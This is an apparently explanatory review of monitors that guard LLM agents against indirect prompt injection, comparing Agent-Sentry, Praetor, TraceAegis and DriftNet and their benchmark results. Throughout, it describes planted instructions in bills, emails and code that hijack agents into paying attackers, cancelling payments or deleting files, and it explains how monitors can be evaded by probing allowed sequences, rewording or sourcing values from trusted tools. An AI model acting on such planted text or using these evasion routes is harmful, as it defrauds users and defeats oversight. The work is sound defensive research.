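The first two columns are identical, and so are the provenance graphs of the two runs. (The table assumes that the words of the note don't also occur in the file.) None of the measurements depends on the account number itself, so a classifier that uses only these features can't distinguish the genuine bill from the doctored one, however much data it has.

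The injected second payment looks different because none of its values appears in the prompt, all of them come from an untrusted file, and it follows a payment that the customer specified. Such a payment would be an outlier at a bank where customers usually name the payee. It would be less unusual at a bank where customers often ask the agent to pay every invoice in a folder, because legitimate runs there would also contain second and third payments to accounts found in files.

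The last row shows why the classifier has to consider the features together. The payment that the customer specified has two copied values, just like the delegated payments, because the bill also contains the amount and the account number. This feature alone would make the payment look suspicious, even though the customer had dictated every detail.

### Adding up small trees

One of the second version's two classifiers combines the features with XGBoost (Chen and Guestrin, 2016), a widely used program for learning from tables of numbers. XGBoost builds many small decision trees. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to an example, such as "Is the hop depth at least 1?", until the example reaches an end point, called a leaf. Each leaf holds a number, and the model adds up the numbers from the leaves the example reaches across all the trees.

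Training proceeds in rounds. As *FairXGBoost* (2020) describes the procedure, each round adds a shallow tree to those already in place and chooses its tests to reduce the error that the earlier trees have left. Trees with enough branches could memorise the training calls one by one, so the program also penalises complexity. In the notation of *Convolution Smoothed Quantile Regression for XGBoost* (2026), a recent extension of the method, the penalty for a tree is

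Ω = γN + ½λ Σ wⱼ²

where N is the number of leaves, wⱼ is the number held by leaf j, and γ and λ set the strength of the penalty. A tree gains from an extra leaf only if the leaf reduces the error by more than it adds to the penalty. The squared term discourages a single leaf from dominating the total.

When there are two classes, the program usually converts the sum s into a score between 0 and 1 with the formula 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˢ). Agent-Sentry allows a call that scores below 0.33, blocks one that scores above 0.66, and treats anything between as ambiguous. Suppose a toy model has only three trees, each testing one feature. With invented leaf values, it might score the four payments as follows.

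| | Delegated bill, genuine or doctored | Payment the customer specified | Injected second payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree 1, prompt share | +0.1 | −1.0 | +0.9 |
| Tree 2, preceding action | −0.2 | −0.2 | +0.7 |
| Tree 3, hop depth | +0.1 | −0.4 | +0.1 |
| Sum | 0.0 | −1.6 | +1.7 |
| Score | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Decision | Ambiguous | Allow | Block |

The classifier rates the delegated bill as ambiguous here, which is appropriate when the features can't distinguish a genuine bill from a doctored one, but this result isn't guaranteed. When calls with identical features have different labels, the trees learn roughly the proportion that are malicious. If the training data contains 40 genuine bills and 60 doctored ones, the score will be near 0.6 and the call will go on to further checks. With 10 genuine bills and 90 doctored ones, the score will be near 0.9 and the monitor will refuse every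 bill of this form. The decision therefore depends on how many attacks the researchers generated, which may have little to do with how often anyone attacks the bank.

For the same reason, a score of 0.66 does not mean that the call has a 66% chance of being malicious. Sequeira and colleagues weight the two classes differently in training to make up for their unequal numbers. XGBoost's *Notes on Parameter Tuning* recommend such weights for users who care only about how the model ranks examples, but warn against them for anyone who needs "the right probability".

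The score can be far from the actual probability that a call is malicious. If the two classes have equal total weight in training and the score is accurate for that mixture, a score of 0.66 corresponds to about two malicious calls for every benign one. But if only one payment in 1,000 at the bank is malicious, a payment with the same evidence against it has about a 0.2% chance of being malicious. Blocking it might still be sensible, because a refused payment delays the customer by a few minutes and a fraudulent one may cost thousands of euros. The thresholds are cut-off points on a ranking, and a bank would have to choose its own based on the harm each kind of mistake does.

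### Warning signs and the rules built from them

The alternative classifier replaces the trees with 11 hand-written tests, or detectors. Eight check for anomalies and can issue a warning. The other three check for signs that a call is legitimate and can issue a confirmation.

| Detector | When it responds |
|---|---|
| Retrieval to action | No benign run had this set of retrievals just before the action |
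| Action to action | No benign run had this preceding action |
| Source integrity | The agent names an untrusted source for a sensitive argument, but the value isn't there word for word |
| Argument source | The named tool never supplied this sensitive argument in a benign run |
| Multi-hop chain | The value passed through more consecutive untrusted retrievals than in any benign run |
| Transformation type | The agent reports an unusual derivation for a sensitive argument |
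| Retrieval necessity | A retrieval that almost always precedes the action is missing |
| Payload source | A free-text argument, such as the body of an email, comes from an untrusted source |
| Prompt anchor | Every sensitive value appears in the user's prompt (confirmation) |
| Trusted provenance | Every sensitive value comes from a trusted tool and appears in its results (confirmation) |
| Recurring motif | The action matches a template from benign runs (confirmation) |

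Several detectors use thresholds or extra conditions to avoid needless warnings. One detector treats a retrieval as necessary if it preceded the action in at least 80% of benign runs. It warns only if that retrieval is missing, the action uses an argument that the retrieval normally supplies, and the value did not come from the prompt. For example, it can catch an agent that overwrites a file it never opened. The transformation detector warns if a derivation type has never occurred for the argument, or if the type occurred in fewer than 10% of benign examples and the value is new.

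The recurring-motif detector uses a deliberately broad template, which consists of the action tool, the derivation types of the arguments, and the trust level of their sources. It ignores which retrievals came first and treats all trusted tools alike. An agent that finds a colleague's address in the staff directory therefore matches the same template as one that finds it in another trusted contact list. This addresses a problem with the first version's lists, which were brittle because every additional lookup could create a new pattern.

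Sequeira and colleagues found each detector too unreliable to act on by itself. Every anomaly detector responded to some benign actions, and every confirming detector responded to some malicious ones. They therefore have a program search the labelled actions for combinations of at least two detectors:

1. A combination of warnings becomes an attack rule if it occurs on a minimum number of malicious actions and on no benign ones.
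2. A combination of confirmations becomes a benign rule if it occurs on a minimum number of benign actions and on no malicious ones.
3. A combination of warnings that occurs on both sides becomes a warning rule, which marks a call as ambiguous, if it is common enough.

The program then selects rules one at a time, always taking the one that covers the most remaining actions, and stops when the next rule would add too little. Eight anomaly detectors can form 247 combinations of two or more, and three confirming detectors can form four, so the program can examine them all.

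An attack rule might combine a warning about the argument's source with one about the retrievals. If the agent takes a new password from a file after a set of lookups that never preceded a password change, both detectors issue warnings and the monitor blocks the change. The developer can see which two warnings led to the decision, whereas the reason for an XGBoost score is spread across many trees. But the rules are sensitive to labelling mistakes, because a single malicious action labelled benign is enough to disqualify an attack rule supported by hundreds of correct examples.

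The rules handle the doctored bill no better than the trees do. If the bank's benign runs include bills paid from files, the sequence is familiar, the file reader has supplied recipients before, and a hop depth of 1 is normal. The account number also appears in the file, as the source-integrity detector requires, so none of the eight anomaly detectors raises a warning. The prompt anchor and trusted provenance don't confirm the payment, because the recipient came from an untrusted file. The payment may follow a recurring template, but the motif detector doesn't confirm it if labelled attacks have the same template. Both bills get no warnings and at most one confirmation, so no rule applies to either.

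### Which injected actions fall outside the bound?

The rule-based classifier allows any call that matches no rule. This is hard to reconcile with the general description of Agent-Sentry, in which the monitor flags any action outside its learned bound. Each rule combines at least two detectors, so a call that triggers only one ordinary warning is allowed, even if the warning is that no benign run contained such a sequence. The first version instead sent all unseen patterns to the judge. The second could do the same by treating unmatched calls as ambiguous, but the judge would then have more calls to review.

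Every call, however unfamiliar, ends up in a leaf of each tree and receives a score. The trees have no explicit default for unfamiliar calls, and they don't flag all of them. If few training examples resembled a call, its score reflects whichever examples happened to share its leaves. The novelty features can raise the score of a call that departs from the agent's history, but only to the extent that novelty coincided with attacks in the training data.

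Both classifiers therefore learn largely a boundary between benign and attack examples, rather than a pure description of normal behaviour. The novelty features and most of the anomaly detectors compare a call with benign runs alone, but labelled attacks determine how much weight each feature has in the trees and which warnings are decisive in the rules. The classifiers may separate known attacks from legitimate calls very well and still misclassify an attack that resembles neither set of examples. Learning from benign runs alone would avoid this dependence on known attacks, but it would also give up the information they contain.

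Sequeira and colleagues also claim, in support of the method, that an injected action always carries a value from an untrusted source. This is plausible for theft, since the thief's account number has to enter the run somewhere. It doesn't hold for every attack, because an attacker can describe a target instead of naming it.

The cancelled rent payment was one such attack, and an injected deletion can work the same way. Suppose an email tells an office agent to delete the largest file on the user's drive, and the agent learns from a trusted list that this is file 13. The untrusted share, the hop depth and the number of copied values are then all 0.

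The trusted-provenance detector would even count in favour of the deletion, because the call's only sensitive value comes from a trusted tool and appears in that tool's results. If users sometimes ask the agent to delete their largest file, the call may also match a recurring template, and the two confirmations together could form a benign rule. The sequence might look unusual, since people rarely delete files after reading their email, but a single warning is not enough to form an attack rule. The trees could flag the call by combining the unusual sequence with the low prompt share, but they would do so reliably only if the training data contained attacks of this sort.

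AgentDojo includes goals that work partly in this way. In one of its travel tasks, the attacker wants the agent to reserve the most expensive hotel in Paris for a certain date. The agent has to look up the hotel, so the planted text gives the date but need not name the hotel. Another goal is to send the attacker as much money as possible. There, the planted text names the account, and the agent has to work out the amount. In both cases an untrusted value, the date or the account, reaches the final call, which is consistent with the claim. Many attacks have this property, but the deletion shows that not all do. The exceptions include acts of sabotage in which nothing is sent to the attacker, so no address is needed.

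### How much the classifier settles

In the second version's tests, the tree classifier reached a decision on 96.1% of actions without help, compared with 54.0% for the rule classifier. Sequeira and colleagues divided the traces into five parts, trained on four and tested on the fifth, and repeated this until each part had served as the test. They kept all rewordings of a request in the same part, so that no classifier was tested on a paraphrase of a request it had seen in training.

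They also scored the monitor without the judge:

| Classifier | Actions it settles | Benign traces allowed, without the judge | Attacked traces blocked, without the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 96.1% | 93.7% | 96.3% |
| Rules | 54.0% | 85.1% | 96.2% |

The last two columns cover only traces that received a decision, which makes the rules in particular look better than they are. Suppose 400 of 1,000 benign traces receive a decision and 340 of those pass. Utility is then 85%, although the monitor has cleared only 34% of the benign traces. Runs with several actions are harder to clear because every action needs a decision. If undecided calls were spread evenly, both actions in a two-action run would be decided about 92% of the time with the trees and 29% of the time with the rules. These shares are rough, since undecided calls probably cluster in certain kinds of request, but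 they show that the rules leave much of the work to later checks.

Among the traces the trees helped decide, the monitor refused 6.3% of the benign ones and missed 3.7% of the attacks. The judge can't correct these mistakes because it reviews only the calls that remain undecided. The rules leave more calls undecided than the trees do, which takes more time and money but gives the judge a chance to allow a legitimate request.

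Sequeira and colleagues also tested three standard wordings of the injection, and the monitor blocked 90.8% to 92.3% of successful attacks, depending on the wording. A narrow range is to be expected, since the structural features don't depend on how politely or urgently the planted text is phrased. The agent's own model is much more sensitive to wording. In 2024, Debenedetti and colleagues found that their "Important message" attack succeeded against GPT-4o in 45.8% of cases in its basic form, but in only 23.7% when the text addressed the model by the wrong name.

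That sensitivity also limits the wording test. The "Important message" wording hijacks agents far more often than older wordings do, and the monitor's test set contains only injections that succeeded. This is probably why the samples for the other two wordings were small, and small samples could hide a real difference. Still, the narrow range is good evidence that an attacker gains little by rephrasing the same instruction. An attacker who understood the classifier would instead change the action, or have the agent fetch the decisive value from a trusted tool.

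## Can the bound be learned from benign runs alone?

Agent-Sentry's verdicts depend partly on the attacks in its training data. The alternative is to learn from benign runs alone, by describing the agent's ordinary behaviour and flagging any call that doesn't fit.

A monitor trained only on benign runs needs no labelled attacks, but someone still has to verify that the training traces are clean, and the traces must cover the agent's legitimate work.

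The two methods differ most in how they treat a call unlike anything in the training data. A monitor trained only on benign runs flags it. This protects against unforeseen attacks but also blocks legitimate new requests, such as the first time a customer asks the agent to read a lease and schedule the rent. A classifier trained on both benign and injected runs may allow or refuse the call, depending on which training examples the call most resembles.

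### Short windows of normal behaviour

The benign-only method is much older than LLM agents. Dang (2026), in *Enforcing Benign Trajectories*, traces it to *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes* (1996). In that paper, Forrest and colleagues recorded short sequences of system calls from healthy programs and treated sequences missing from the record as signs of an intrusion. System calls are the requests a program makes to the operating system, for example to open a file. A program under an attacker's control still needs them to do damage, and it will often make them in an unusual order.

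The same method works with tool calls. Suppose a bank has three benign traces and records every pair of consecutive calls.

| Benign trace | Pairs it adds to the record |
|---|---|
| Read file, send money | Read file → send money |
| Check balance, read file, list scheduled payments | Check balance → read file; read file → list scheduled payments |
| List scheduled payments, cancel payment | List scheduled payments → cancel payment |

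A customer now asks for a summary of bills.txt, which contains a planted instruction to change the account password. The agent reads the file and then calls the password tool. That pair isn't among the four in the record, so the monitor stops the call, even though its training data contained no attacks.

If the planted line tells the agent to cancel the customer's rent payment, the agent reads the file, lists the scheduled payments and cancels the rent payment. Both pairs are in the record, one from the second trace and one from the third, so the cancellation goes through.

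A record of three consecutive calls would stop the attack, because no benign trace contains those three in a row. But it would also block a customer's request to check the balance, read a bill and pay it, because the benign traces contain each pair of calls but not all three in a row. Longer windows therefore catch more attacks but need more traces to cover legitimate requests. They don't help with the doctored electricity bill, which produces the same sequence of calls as the first trace.

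### A firewall built from recorded sequences

Dang's own system, Praetor, applies this method to agents that follow a fairly fixed routine. It targets attacks whose individual calls look harmless. For example, a customer-service agent normally reads a ticket, writes a summary and sends an email. Planted text in the ticket makes it skip the summary and email an outsider. The agent may use both tools, but no benign run sends an email straight after reading a ticket.

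Praetor converts the benign traces into a set of states, each consisting of the latest tool and up to three tools before it, and records which tools came next. It discards states with fewer than three recorded continuations. For every remaining step from one state to another, it also learns limits on the arguments:

- A number must lie between the smallest and largest values in the benign traces, with 5% added at either end. If past payments ranged from €60 to €100, Praetor accepts €57 to €105.
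- A value from a fixed set of categories must be one that occurred before.
- A piece of text must be close enough in meaning to earlier texts. Praetor measures this by converting each text into a list of numbers and comparing it with the average of the earlier ones.

When the agent proposes a call, Praetor looks up the current state and blocks the call if the step is missing or an argument falls outside its limits. The check takes about 2.2 milliseconds because all the learning happens beforehand.

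Dang trained the customer-service monitor on 400 benign traces from ToolBench, a public collection of tool-use examples, and kept 100 more for testing. The attacks, used only for testing, came from Agent Security Bench, with 1,000 attempts per type of attack in each scenario. Across customer service, operating-system tasks and database administration, indirect injections succeeded in 78.1% of attempts without protection and in 4.0% with Praetor. With Praetor, none of the 3,000 multi-step attempts to steal data succeeded, while Aegis, a firewall that mostly examines calls one at a time, let 35.0% through.

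Some of these attacks could have been detected without modelling sequences of tool calls. In the customer-service scenario, 42% of the multi-step thefts ended with a tool that never occurred in the benign traces, so a list of permitted tools would have blocked them. The share was 28% for database administration and 15% for operating-system tasks. The benign and attacked runs also came from different benchmarks, which may make them easier to tell apart than benign and attacked runs of a single real agent.

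Dang also varied the number of earlier tools in each state, using 200 attacks that opened with three harmless calls. All of the attacks succeeded with one earlier tool, 45% with two and none with three. The last result was almost guaranteed because Dang designed the attacks to end in a step missing from the benign record. The effect of longer windows on benign tasks is more informative. Praetor caused 2.0% of these tasks to fail with three earlier tools, 3.2% with four and 7.1% with five. The 2.0% figure comes from two failures in 100 tasks, but the rate fell to 0.2% when Dang trained on 5,000 traces, which suggests that many false alarms came from legitimate sequences too rare to appear in the smaller set.

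The method works less well when benign runs vary more, because the variation leaves an attacker more sequences to use. Averaged over all attack types, the attack success rate was 2.2% in the three structured scenarios, 8.6% for a travel planner and 12.6% for a research agent.

Changes to the agent cause the opposite problem. When Dang replaced a fifth of the tools, 24.0% of benign tasks failed. Adding 350 new human-approved sequences reduced this to 3.8%. The work was estimated at 8.75 hours, or a minute and a half per sequence. A reviewer working at that speed could easily approve an attack by mistake, and Praetor would then accept it as normal.

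The argument limits matter because a determined attacker can learn the permitted sequences. Dang gave a simulated attacker 100 test calls, with only "allowed" or "blocked" as feedback, and the attacker recovered 88% of the permitted next steps. The limits still kept the attack success rate to 1.2%. They were weaker against rewording: 18% of 500 malicious texts passed after a program replaced words with synonyms. Praetor therefore requires sensitive arguments, such as file paths, to match a value from the benign traces exactly.

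### Workflows and the conditions behind them

A record of sequences grows quickly when an agent can do the same job in several orders. *TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025), from the National University of Singapore and Ant Group, deals with this by splitting runs into smaller units. It also learns only from normal traces.

One of their test agents directs patients to hospital departments. It looks up the accepted terms for symptoms, asks another tool which departments to visit, and fetches a checklist from each. A patient with ankle pain and psychological discomfort needs orthopaedics and psychiatry, and the agent may fetch the two checklists in either order. TraceAegis works out from the traces that the departments are interchangeable and stores two units:

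- symptom terms → recommendation → orthopaedics
- symptom terms → recommendation → psychiatry

A new run passes the structural check if each of its units has occurred before. The agent has 18 departments, so 18 such units can cover every combination of them. In tests without this division into units, the score in the clinic scenario dropped from 0.965 to 0.756, on a scale explained below.

If the structure is familiar, TraceAegis then checks the conditions. An LLM reads the tools' inputs and results in the benign runs and lists the conditions under which each unit occurred, for instance that referrals to orthopaedics followed knee or arm pain. During a new run, an LLM compares the current conditions with that list. A referral to psychiatry for back pain fails this check even though the sequence of calls is normal. Unlike Praetor's lookup, the check has to interpret tool results, which may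 contain an attacker's text.

Liu and colleagues tested the clinic agent and a purchasing agent for a car manufacturer. For each they generated 1,300 benign and 300 abnormal traces. Half of the abnormal traces had an unfamiliar sequence of calls, and the other half had a familiar sequence with the wrong content. The researchers report F1, which combines two measures. Precision is the share of flagged runs that are abnormal, and recall is the share of abnormal runs that the monitor flags:

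F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

With the best choice of LLM, TraceAegis achieved an F1 of 0.965 for the clinic and 0.936 for purchasing. The learned rules raised DeepSeek-V3's F1 on the clinic runs from 0.850 to 0.965. The accuracy figures imply that each test included about 300 benign runs, of which TraceAegis wrongly flagged about 10 for the clinic and 18 for purchasing. Liu and colleagues don't state whether the training data included these runs. If it did, TraceAegis would probably raise more false alarms on new requests.

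In purchasing, TraceAegis caught all 150 anomalous runs with an unfamiliar sequence, whichever of the five LLMs it used. It caught between 64 and 130 of the 150 anomalous runs with a familiar sequence, depending on the LLM. Benign traces were enough to establish which sequences were normal, but judging the content still required a capable model.

Besides prompt injections, these anomalies include runs where a user asked for something outside the agent's job. In the familiar but abnormal purchasing runs, users sent a request to the wrong department, for example by treating a supplier audit as equipment. The threat model for indirect injection assumes an honest user, so the scores don't measure how many indirect injections the system would stop.

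A trial at a technology company, using an agent that searches code for security flaws, came closer to a real attack. In one case, an instruction hidden in a public code repository made the agent write its report before running the tests the report should have covered. TraceAegis flagged 132 of 140 planted deviations of this general kind. Liu and colleagues don't report how many normal runs it flagged in the same trial, so it is unknown how much work false alarms would create for the company's engineers.

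A neural network can also learn from benign runs without storing explicit sequences. *Trajectory Guard* (Advani, 2026) uses a sequence autoencoder, a network that compresses a run into a few numbers, then tries to reconstruct it. Training on benign runs makes the network good at reconstructing similar runs, so a large error suggests unusual behaviour. Such a network can tolerate small variations that a lookup would refuse, but a reconstruction error gives the operator less explanation than a missing step. There is little evidence on how well Trajectory Guard detects hijacking, because its data don't mark prompt injections, according to *AgentDrift* (Pinjari and Saint-Germain, 2026). Dang left it out of the comparison with Praetor because the code and trained model were not readily available.

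*SentinelAgent* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2025) also looks for anomalies in a graph of the interactions between several agents and their tools. An LLM decides whether an interaction breaks a security policy, and people refine the policies and review the alerts. This method is closer to rules written in advance than to a learned bound, and it doesn't depend on a training set of benign or attacked runs. Liu and colleagues object that predefined policies make it harder to detect unforeseen attacks.

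### Does a model trained on attacks find the injected step?

After an attack, an operator needs to know which document carried the instruction and which actions to undo. A flag on the whole run doesn't provide this. Pinjari and Saint-Germain, of Northern Arizona University, built the AgentDrift benchmark to train and test monitors that label individual steps. It contains 12,536 synthetic runs by email, banking, web, coding and medical agents:

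- 4,000 ordinary benign runs
- 5,536 runs in which the agent followed an injection
- 1,500 runs in which the agent read an injection and refused it
- 1,500 honest runs that look suspicious, for instance because a colleague asks the agent to forward a document to the company's own audit address

Each of the 71,024 steps has one of four labels: benign, injection point, hijacked or failed injection. An LLM, Llama-3.3-70B, wrote the runs and their labels. Pinjari and Saint-Germain checked a sample of 1,200 runs by hand and found 99.6% of the labels correct.

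*DriftNet* (Pinjari and Saint-Germain, 2026) describes a detector trained on this data. The detector converts the text of each step, including the tool's result and the agent's written reasoning, into 768 numbers. Four more numbers indicate whether the agent's tool-call arguments contain email addresses or links from outside the user's known contacts. A small transformer, the type of neural network behind LLMs, then relates each step to the others and outputs a verdict on the run and a label for every step. The training set of 9,081 runs included attacks with every step labeled, so DriftNet does not learn from benign runs alone.

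On 1,722 test runs based on tasks absent from the training data, DriftNet detected 763 of the 775 attacked runs. It wrongly flagged 8 of 525 ordinary benign runs, 6 of 204 suspicious-looking benign runs, and none of the 218 runs in which the agent had refused the injection. A simpler model that counted warning signs, such as suspicious keywords and outside addresses, detected 57.9% of the attacks. DriftNet identified the exact injected step in 98.7% of attacked runs.

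That last figure is less impressive than it looks, because the injections occur at predictable steps. In 3,136 of AgentDrift's attacked runs, every step after the injection serves the attacker, and the injection is at step 3 in 2,850 of these. In the other 2,400, the agent either recovers after a step or two or acts on the injected instruction after a delay, and the injection is at step 2 in 2,397 of these. A rule based only on the type of attack could therefore locate the injection in 5,247 of the 5,536 runs, or about 95%, without using the planted text.

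DriftNet's errors fit this explanation. When it got the injected step wrong, it was never off by one step, and it had nearly always failed to recognise the attack. Finding the step may have been almost automatic once the model recognised the run and its type. The delayed attacks provide better evidence because the model also has to pick out a single hijacked action among benign ones. On these attacks, the steps DriftNet marked as hijacked had an average overlap of 0.936 with the correct ones, where 1 is a perfect match.

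It is also unclear how DriftNet recognises attacked runs. Because of how the generation jobs ran, most of the invented users and companies in four of the five domains appear in only one kind of run. Pinjari and Saint-Germain found that a lookup table of which kind of run each invented user and their contacts belonged to could correctly classify 86.9% of DriftNet's test runs as attacked or not. DriftNet's input includes these names too, so it could be using them. But names can't explain its F1 of 0.990 in the email domain, where all kinds of run share the same users and the lookup does worse than always guessing the most common answer.

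DriftNet may rely partly on the agent's written reasoning. The instructions for generating the data required agents to explain what had gone wrong when they recovered from an attack, and to give a specific reason when they refused an injection. DriftNet can read both explanations, but real agents often give no such explanation, as Zhu and colleagues found with Qwen-2.5-14B.

The results therefore show that DriftNet recognises attacked runs in this benchmark, but not that it locates injections by their meaning. A better test would vary the position of the injection, replace the names and remove the agent's reasoning. Pinjari and Saint-Germain recommend hiding the names or testing on users absent from the training data, but they haven't yet done either. They also haven't tested DriftNet on real agents' logs or against attackers who know how it works.

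DriftNet can't yet replace a monitor that blocks calls, because it runs on completed logs. It may use step 5 to work out what happened at step 3, but by then a payment made at step 3 has already gone through. Pinjari and Saint-Germain suggest running it on unfinished logs, but its accuracy could drop, especially where the agent's later explanation reveals the attack.

### What the scores have in common

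The main results look similar at first sight, but they measure different things.

| System | Attacks in training | Result on attacks | Result on honest work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praetor | No | Indirect injections succeed in 4.0% of attempts, down from 78.1% | 2 of 100 tasks fail |
| TraceAegis | No | Flags 96% of abnormal clinic runs and 93% of abnormal purchasing runs | Flags about 3% and 6% of benign runs |
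| DriftNet | Yes | Flags 98.5% of attacked runs | Flags 1.5% of ordinary benign runs |

Dang counts a benign task as lost only if it fails in the end, and an agent can try again after a blocked call. Praetor blocked 12 calls in the 100 benign test runs, but only two tasks failed. Under Agent-Sentry's definition of utility, which counts a run as lost if any action is flagged, up to 12 of the 100 runs might have been lost.

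The attack figures also have different denominators. Praetor's success rate covers all attempts, including those the agent would have ignored, while Agent-Sentry's block rate covers only injections that worked. Praetor cut the success rate of indirect injections from 78.1% to 4.0%, so it prevented about 95% of those that would otherwise have succeeded, a figure roughly comparable to Agent-Sentry's block rate. But the agents and attacks still differ, so this comparison doesn't show that either monitor is better.

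F1 also depends on how common attacks are in the test. About half of the runs in the TraceAegis tests were abnormal, and 97% of the flagged clinic runs were real anomalies. At the same error rates but with one abnormal run in 1,000, about 3% of the flagged runs would be real anomalies.

None of these three studies trains a benign-only monitor and an attack-trained one on the same traces, so they can't show how much the attack examples help. Researchers could test this with AgentDrift by training one monitor on its benign runs and another on all its runs except the delayed attacks, then comparing how many delayed attacks each catches at the same false-alarm rate. They would have to hide the invented names first, or both monitors might just learn which users get attacked.

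## When can a list of known values clear a doubtful call?

The genuine electricity bill and the doctored one differ only in the account number, so the classifier can't distinguish them. If it labels such a payment "ambiguous", Agent-Sentry runs a second check that compares the payment's values with a value allowlist, a stored list of sensitive values from earlier benign runs.

Monitors for ordinary software have long used past values. *On the Detection of Anomalous System Call Arguments* (Kruegel, Mutz and colleagues, 2003) modelled the arguments that programs normally pass to the operating system in individual calls, but not the order of the calls. Praetor, the firewall built from recorded sequences, blocks a call if a sensitive argument doesn't match a value from the benign traces. Agent-Sentry uses its list only to clear doubtful calls, never to block them, and sends the rest to an LLM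 judge for the final decision.

### What goes on the list

Each entry in the list is a triple of tool, argument and value, such as (send money, recipient, account ending in 4417). The value is known only for that tool and argument. For example, emails to a colleague in benign runs don't make the colleague a known recipient for shared files.

Sequeira and colleagues name 21 sensitive arguments across the seven agents they tested. They treat 16 as listable because the same values recur.

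| What the value decides | Arguments | Listable? |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives money or messages | Recipient, list of recipients, account, IBAN | Yes |
| Which people are involved | User, user's email address, event participants | Yes |
| Who gets access or control | Password, SSH key, collaborator's email address, new owner's email address, new owner's username | Yes |
| Which item is affected | File, product, list of products, discount code | Yes |
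| How much, or with which code | Amount, one-time password | No, the values change each time |
| What the agent writes or links to | Message body, file content, web address | No, the values are nearly always unique |

Passwords fit poorly in the upper group. A good new password has never been used by anyone, so the list can only clear bad ones. A file of customers' past passwords would also be useful to any thief who stole it.

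The five unlisted arguments matter more, because the check ignores them. If the customer names a regular payee and the agent reads the amount from a bill, the list can clear a payment of €8,420 as well as one of €84.20. An email to a known colleague can also pass with any text in its body.

### The rule

The formula in the paper is loosely written, but its figure and worked example settle how to read it. For a call that the classifier has left ambiguous, the check works as follows:

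1. If the call has no listable argument, it stays ambiguous.
2. If any listable value is missing from the list for that tool and argument, the call stays ambiguous.
3. If the monitor can't verify the source of any listable value, the call stays ambiguous. An untrusted retrieval doesn't count as a verified source.
4. Otherwise the monitor allows the call.

Without the first step, a call that only posts text to a web address would pass automatically, because it contains no value that could fail the other tests.

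Suppose the bank's benign runs include payments to the account ending in 4417, and the classifier labeled each of these calls ambiguous, perhaps because the agent made an unusual lookup first.

| Call | On the list? | Source verified? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The customer types the number of a regular payee, 4417 | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
| The customer types the number of a new payee, 3051 | No | Yes | Still ambiguous |
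| An untrusted email supplies the number of the regular payee, 4417 | Yes | No | Still ambiguous |
| The genuine bill in bills.txt supplies 4417 | Yes | No | Still ambiguous |
| The doctored bill in bills.txt supplies 9902 | No | No | Still ambiguous |

The second row's caution is needed even though the threat model trusts the user and the user typed the number, because a user may mention an account without wanting to pay it. A customer might ask, "Has the account ending in 9902 ever charged me?", and a planted line in the results could then tell the agent to pay that account. The number would have a verified source, so only its absence from the list would keep the check from clearing the payment.

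In the last two rows, the monitor has information that separates the two bills for the first time, because it has a record of 4417 but not of 9902. The rule doesn't use this difference, since both numbers fail for coming from an untrusted file. The judge doesn't receive it either. Its input is the request, the proposed call, the origin of the arguments, some earlier calls and extracts from the retrieved text, none of which shows that the customer has paid 4417 for years.

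### The case of Lily White

Without the third step, the check would clear every call whose values are on the list, including some that an attacker planted, as one case from the tests shows. In the simulated office, lily.white@gmail.com is a proper recipient in some tasks because the user asks the agent to email her. In another task, the user only wants to delete a calendar event, but a planted instruction tells the agent to send Lily an email with text that the attacker wrote.

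A list that contains only addresses must fail in one of these tasks, because including Lily's address lets the attacker's email go out, while omitting it prevents the user from writing to her. Sequeira and colleagues use this case to argue against Progent, a system whose policies restrict which tools an agent may call and with which values.

In this attack, Agent-Sentry's classifier first labels the email ambiguous because a sensitive argument has an untrusted source. Lily's address is on the value check's list, but it reached the agent through an untrusted tool result, so the call stays ambiguous. The judge then blocks the call because nothing in the request is about an email.

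The list couldn't clear the email because of where the address came from, but the judge blocked the email because the user hadn't asked for one. A legitimate request to answer Lily's latest message would also take her address from the inbox, and the list couldn't clear that email either. Sequeira and colleagues are therefore only partly right to conclude that the decision depends on where the address came from and not on whether it is on a list.

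Under the rule as described, the value check can clear an email even when an attack has altered its body. Suppose the user asks the agent to email the meeting notes to lily.white@gmail.com, and a planted line in the notes makes the agent add a false claim to the message. The address is on the list and comes from the request, so both conditions hold. The check would clear the email based on the recipient alone, even if the classifier had marked the call as ambiguous because the body came from an untrusted source.

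### Known, trusted and still wrong

A value can also be familiar and come from a trusted source without being the one the user meant. *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) tests 50 attacks of this kind. In one, the user asks for their manager and the agent picks the legal team's address, which it found in the company's directory. A check based only on provenance let all 50 through. Agent-Sentry's list would have the same problem if earlier runs included emails to the legal team and the directory counted as a verified source, because a triple doesn't record whose address it holds or how that person is related to the user.

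One remedy is to require every value to appear word for word in the request. In the same tests, such a check blocked all 50 attacks but also refused 16 of 50 legitimate tasks, because the users had referred to a person or an endpoint (the address of an online service) by another name. People seldom give an account number when they tell an assistant to "pay the landlord".

IntentFlow, the paper's proposed system, has a registry that links such names to actual values. It uses this to identify which endpoint the user meant and compare that with the agent's choice. IntentFlow blocked all 50 attacks and carried out all 50 legitimate tasks. A version without the registry let through all 10 attacks that swapped one endpoint for another. The registry therefore supplies the link between names and values that a plain list lacks, but somebody has to keep it correct.

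In a separate test with 30 legitimate requests, a version that refused whatever it couldn't resolve carried out only 14. When the system asked the user about the unresolved cases instead, it carried out 28, though this assumes that users always answer correctly.

### How many calls the list clears

The trees leave 3.9% of actions ambiguous, and the list clears about a fifth of these, or 0.8% of all actions. The rules leave far more actions ambiguous, and the list clears about a third of these, or 15.0% of all actions. These are averages, and the results vary widely between agents. The figures below are for the rules and are calculated from the results Sequeira and colleagues report.

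| Agent | Actions left ambiguous by the rules | Actions cleared by the list | Share of ambiguous actions cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 17.8% | 0.7% | 4% |
| Slack | 55.5% | 17.6% | 32% |
| Travel | 40.5% | 9.1% | 22% |
| Office | 41.6% | 14.2% | 34% |
| GitHub (code hosting) | 61.9% | 8.7% | 14% |
| Daily life | 55.2% | 38.0% | 69% |
| Shopping | 49.6% | 16.4% | 33% |

The list helps least with the banking agent, probably because many doubtful payments go to a recipient taken from a bill or another file. The list cannot clear those payments, even when the recipient is familiar.

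Some evidence suggests that the list rarely clears an attack. With the rules, the complete monitor stopped every attack on the travel agent, so none of the list's clearances there let one through. For the daily-life agent, where the list cleared the most, the monitor missed 0.8% of attacks. The results for the office agent are less reassuring. With the judge switched off, 17.2% of the attacked office runs that received a decision got through, so either the rules or the list must have allowed them, but the published figures don't separate the two.

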